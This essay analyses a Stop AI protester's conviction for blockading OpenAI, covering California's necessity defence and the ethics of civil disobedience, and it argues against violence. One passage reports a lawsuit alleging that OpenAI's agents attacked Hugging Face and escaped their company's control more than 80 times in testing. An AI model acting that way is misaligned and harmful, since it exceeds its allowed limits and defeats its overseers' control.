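The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer says that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge on free speech grounds. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives 14 August as the start of her jail term.

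Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence says whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Other evidence only hints that he did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about AI, testified for Kaufmyn, so the jury probably heard something about the danger, but he could have testified about her state of mind without any instruction on necessity. A subheading in ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jury was not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, but a subheading is weak evidence of the judge's instructions.

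### California's conditions

Less than six weeks before that announcement, the California Court of Appeal had explained what such a defendant must show, in its 30 April opinion in *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (animallaw.info, 2026). Hsiung, a lawyer, co-founded the animal rights network Direct Action Everywhere. In 2018 he led several hundred activists onto an egg farm with about 800,000 hens, and some of them entered barns and took chickens that looked ill. In 2019 he advised activists who took ducks from another farm. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider necessity, and the jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass.

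The defence has six conditions in California, and a judge may keep it from the jury if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for even one of them. The appeal judges rejected Hsiung's plea because there was no emergency, and they doubted that he had run out of legal alternatives. The last column of the table is an estimate of how Kaufmyn's plea would fare.

| Condition | Hsiung | Kaufmyn |
|---|---|---|
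| An emergency threatening significant harm | Not met | Doubtful, because the group had planned the blockade |
| No adequate legal alternative | Doubtful | Doubtful, because she could campaign for a law |
| No greater danger created than avoided | Not decided | Probably met |
| An actual belief that the act was necessary | Not decided | Probably met |
| A reasonable belief | Not decided | Arguable, with Russell's help |
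| No substantial contribution to the emergency | Not decided | Met |

The judges inferred the lack of an emergency mainly from Hsiung's preparations. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian and trained people to enter barns in biohazard suits, and they timed both actions to fit an annual conference. This reasoning is not quite convincing, because a sick hen needs help just as much if she was also sick last month. Christopher Berry, a lawyer for an animal rights group, makes this point in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), and an earlier California decision gives it some support. The court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park could put necessity to the jury. His need for sleep was predictable, but he had nowhere else to sleep.

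Long planning matters more as evidence about the alternatives, because someone with time to rehearse a rescue also has time to seek a search warrant. California law lets anyone swear a complaint of animal cruelty before a magistrate, who must issue a warrant if satisfied that the complaint is in order. Hsiung had complained repeatedly to the sheriff and the district attorney, without result, but nothing on animallaw.info indicates that he ever swore a complaint before a magistrate.

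Kaufmyn had no comparable procedure to use, since no magistrate will issue a warrant against a company for endangering humanity. In that respect her case was better than Hsiung's. But her group had also been planning. Members had blocked OpenAI's entrances in September and October 2024, and Stop AI had announced a necessity defence for the resulting trial, then due to start in January 2025. The February blockade was therefore hard to present as a sudden response to an unforeseen danger. She also faced a discouraging precedent from 1985, when the same appeal court refused the defence to people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant, because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative.

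### An honest mistake about the law

The appeal court nevertheless reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions. He had carried with him a law professor's written opinion that necessity would cover the rescue at the egg farm, and a former federal prosecutor had given him similar advice about the ducks. The trial judge had kept those parts of their advice from the jury. The appeal court held that this was a mistake, because two of the charges, conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a lawful business, required a specific intent. If Hsiung honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made his conduct lawful, he might not have had that intent.

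The third conviction, for refusing to leave the egg farm, stood. Simpson explains to farm owners in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that this offence requires only general intent, so a mistake about the law is not a defence.

In some ways this defence resembles an excuse. The court had already decided that the trespass was unlawful, so Hsiung's belief could help him only by showing that he had acted without a guilty mind. His position is something like that of the woman who shot the meter-reader, except that she was wrong about the facts and he was wrong about the law. But an excuse ought to cover everything he did under the same mistake, and Hsiung's belief could clear him of trespassing to interfere with a business while leaving him guilty of refusing to go home. In Robinson's classification the defence is a failure of proof, which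 denies part of the offence. It is also easier to establish than most excuses, because the belief has to be honest but need not be reasonable, although a wholly unreasonable belief may be evidence of bad faith.

Under the ruling, getting a lawyer's opinion beforehand helps an activist show an honest mistake, but it is evidence that there was no emergency. Simpson warns that an opinion from a sympathetic lawyer may also damage the activist's claim of good faith.

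Roemer reported in July that both sides had asked California's supreme court to review the case. The state's attorney general objects that the ruling makes "a defendant's own moral code" a defence. The objection goes too far, because the court required a belief that the act was legally justified, and a person can think an act morally right while knowing that it is a crime. In practice, though, a jury will struggle to tell these beliefs apart, because the necessity defence depends on which evil is greater. An activist who is sure which evil is morally greater may easily assume that the act is legally justified too.

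One of Kaufmyn's convictions was under the same trespass provision, so in principle she could have argued that she honestly thought the blockade was lawful. Reichstadter spoke of a right, which suggests that he thought it was. Kaufmyn's remark before the trial, "I'm willing to accept the consequences", is more ambiguous, because she could equally have said it knowing that she was breaking the law and thinking it worth doing.

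### Whether the blockade was permissible

A court can convict someone for an act that was morally right, so Kaufmyn's conviction does not settle whether she should have joined the blockade. At a press conference before her trial, the AI researcher David Krueger said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". If a man points a real gun at you, you may knock it out of his hand, whether he is wicked or insane. If OpenAI's work is wrongful, and competitive pressure at most excuses it, then outsiders have no duty to put up with it, just as the passenger in the lift has no duty to put up with the knife.

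It doesn't follow that they may respond however they like. The passenger, for example, may not set fire to the building. An act of resistance must have some prospect of reducing the danger, do no more harm than necessary, be proportionate to what it can achieve, and be better than the lawful means available. All this assumes that the firm's conduct is wrongful. If OpenAI were like Marlow, the invented firm that lowers the total risk, shutting it down would make Kaufmyn and everyone else less safe, so she could not even claim the permission that the villagers have to protect their own lives.

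The blockade did almost nothing directly to stop OpenAI, the gunman in Krueger's analogy. KQED reports that OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday. Even on a weekday, a chain on an office door doesn't stop a model from training in a data centre elsewhere. At the rate that the AI Futures Project's model implied for Anthropic's six-week delay, stopping all of OpenAI's pretraining for a whole day would gain the world less than two hours.

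The protesters could hope for attention. Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to Altman's subpoena. This is partly true, but the blockades seem to have drawn less attention than the punishment. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to the press conference before the trial. Once Kaufmyn was in jail, she could explain her views to a national audience in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

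That makes the blockade an act of civil disobedience, a public breach of the law meant to persuade other people. Civil disobedience can be justified, but it fits badly into a defence about averting harm, because the blockade could avert the harm only if legislators later changed their minds. The protesters would also have to explain what the chain added to a protest on the sidewalk, where the police had offered to let them stay. It probably added an arrest, which gave them some reason to use it, since arrests make news, but that doesn't show they had no alternative.

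### Whether legal channels are too slow

Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Her question is fair, because legislatures can easily take three years over a bill, and none of the serious proposals before Congress has become law. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings. Four months is quick for such a lawsuit, but it still came after the attack, and nobody would be left to sue after an attack that killed everyone.

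A blockade is no quicker, however, if it works by persuading the public, because it still depends on voters and legislators, and the protesters also face a trial. *Lovercamp* allowed a prisoner to skip the authorities if earlier complaints had been futile, but she could then get out of danger by running, which nobody could do by locking OpenAI's door. Kaufmyn seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. After her conviction, she said the group was turning towards City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

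However, Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI and briefs lawmakers about superintelligence, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about its dangers. He thinks lack of awareness is the main obstacle and advises citizens to contact their representatives. If he is right about the obstacle, the jailing of a retired teacher may do more good than another letter to Congress. That supports a modest case for the blockade as publicity, provided it does very little harm.

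### Why violence fails

The blockade did very little harm (someone had to cut a chain), which is the best thing about it as an act of resistance. Almost any contribution to safety would outweigh that harm when eight billion lives could be lost. If the protest had only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it would save eight lives on average.

But the same calculation would seem to permit killing seven people. A calculation that weighs an act against extinction rules out almost nothing, so anyone who relies on it needs other limits. Stop AI had to face this problem among its own members. According to KQED, the group said in November 2025 that its co-founder Sam Kirchner had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. Kirchner has since said he is no longer associated with the group.

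An attack on employees would fail every test that the blockade passes and do no better on the others. Killing a researcher would not stop her company or its rivals, and it would probably discredit everyone who shares the killer's fears. Lawful means would still be open. On McMahan's account, a receptionist at OpenAI is not liable to be killed, because she is not responsible for the danger, and an engineer who sincerely believes that her work makes AI safer has at most a small share of the responsibility. Her death would be certain and would barely reduce the danger.

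The possibility of error matters even more. If the protesters are wrong about AI, chaining a door does almost no lasting harm because someone can cut the chain, but nobody can undo a killing. Other people have been just as certain that a lawful activity was destroying innocent lives. The opinion on animallaw.info cites a 1991 case in which a California court refused the necessity defence to someone who had committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic. A moral rule that let people use violence whenever they were sincerely convinced of a great evil would have to cover the clinic as well as the AI lab. The rule cannot apply only to those who turn out to be right, because everyone who uses it will expect to be right.

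### The prosecutor's answer

Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's announcement does not identify anyone the blockade endangered. A chained door can trap people in a fire, which is a good reason to forbid chaining one, but the offices were closed that day, so this was less likely. Kaufmyn could also reply with the same charge, since she accuses OpenAI of endangering the public as a means to an end.

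Jenkins has a better argument based on the police officers' offer. The protesters could have kept their signs, bullhorn and audience by moving a few feet. The law required them to give up only the power to decide for themselves that a business must close, and there is good reason to withhold that power from people who cannot show in advance that they are right.

The *Hsiung* judges quoted a colleague, Clinton White, who wrote in the missile case that people who defy valid laws "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences" and hope that historians will be kind to them. That reasoning allows a court to convict Kaufmyn without deciding whether she was morally wrong. The hope of a kind historian is little comfort to someone who fears extinction, because no historians will be left if she is right and nobody listens.

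The jail term is harder to defend than the conviction. It was far below the year the protester could have received, so Begert may well have treated her motives as mitigating. Khan, writing for a human rights group, condemns the jail term as punishment for peaceful protest. That is not quite accurate, because the protester could have demonstrated on the sidewalk. But she had hurt nobody. The judge had also already ordered her to keep 20 yards away and to pay fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Those measures would have protected OpenAI's doors about as well as a week in jail.
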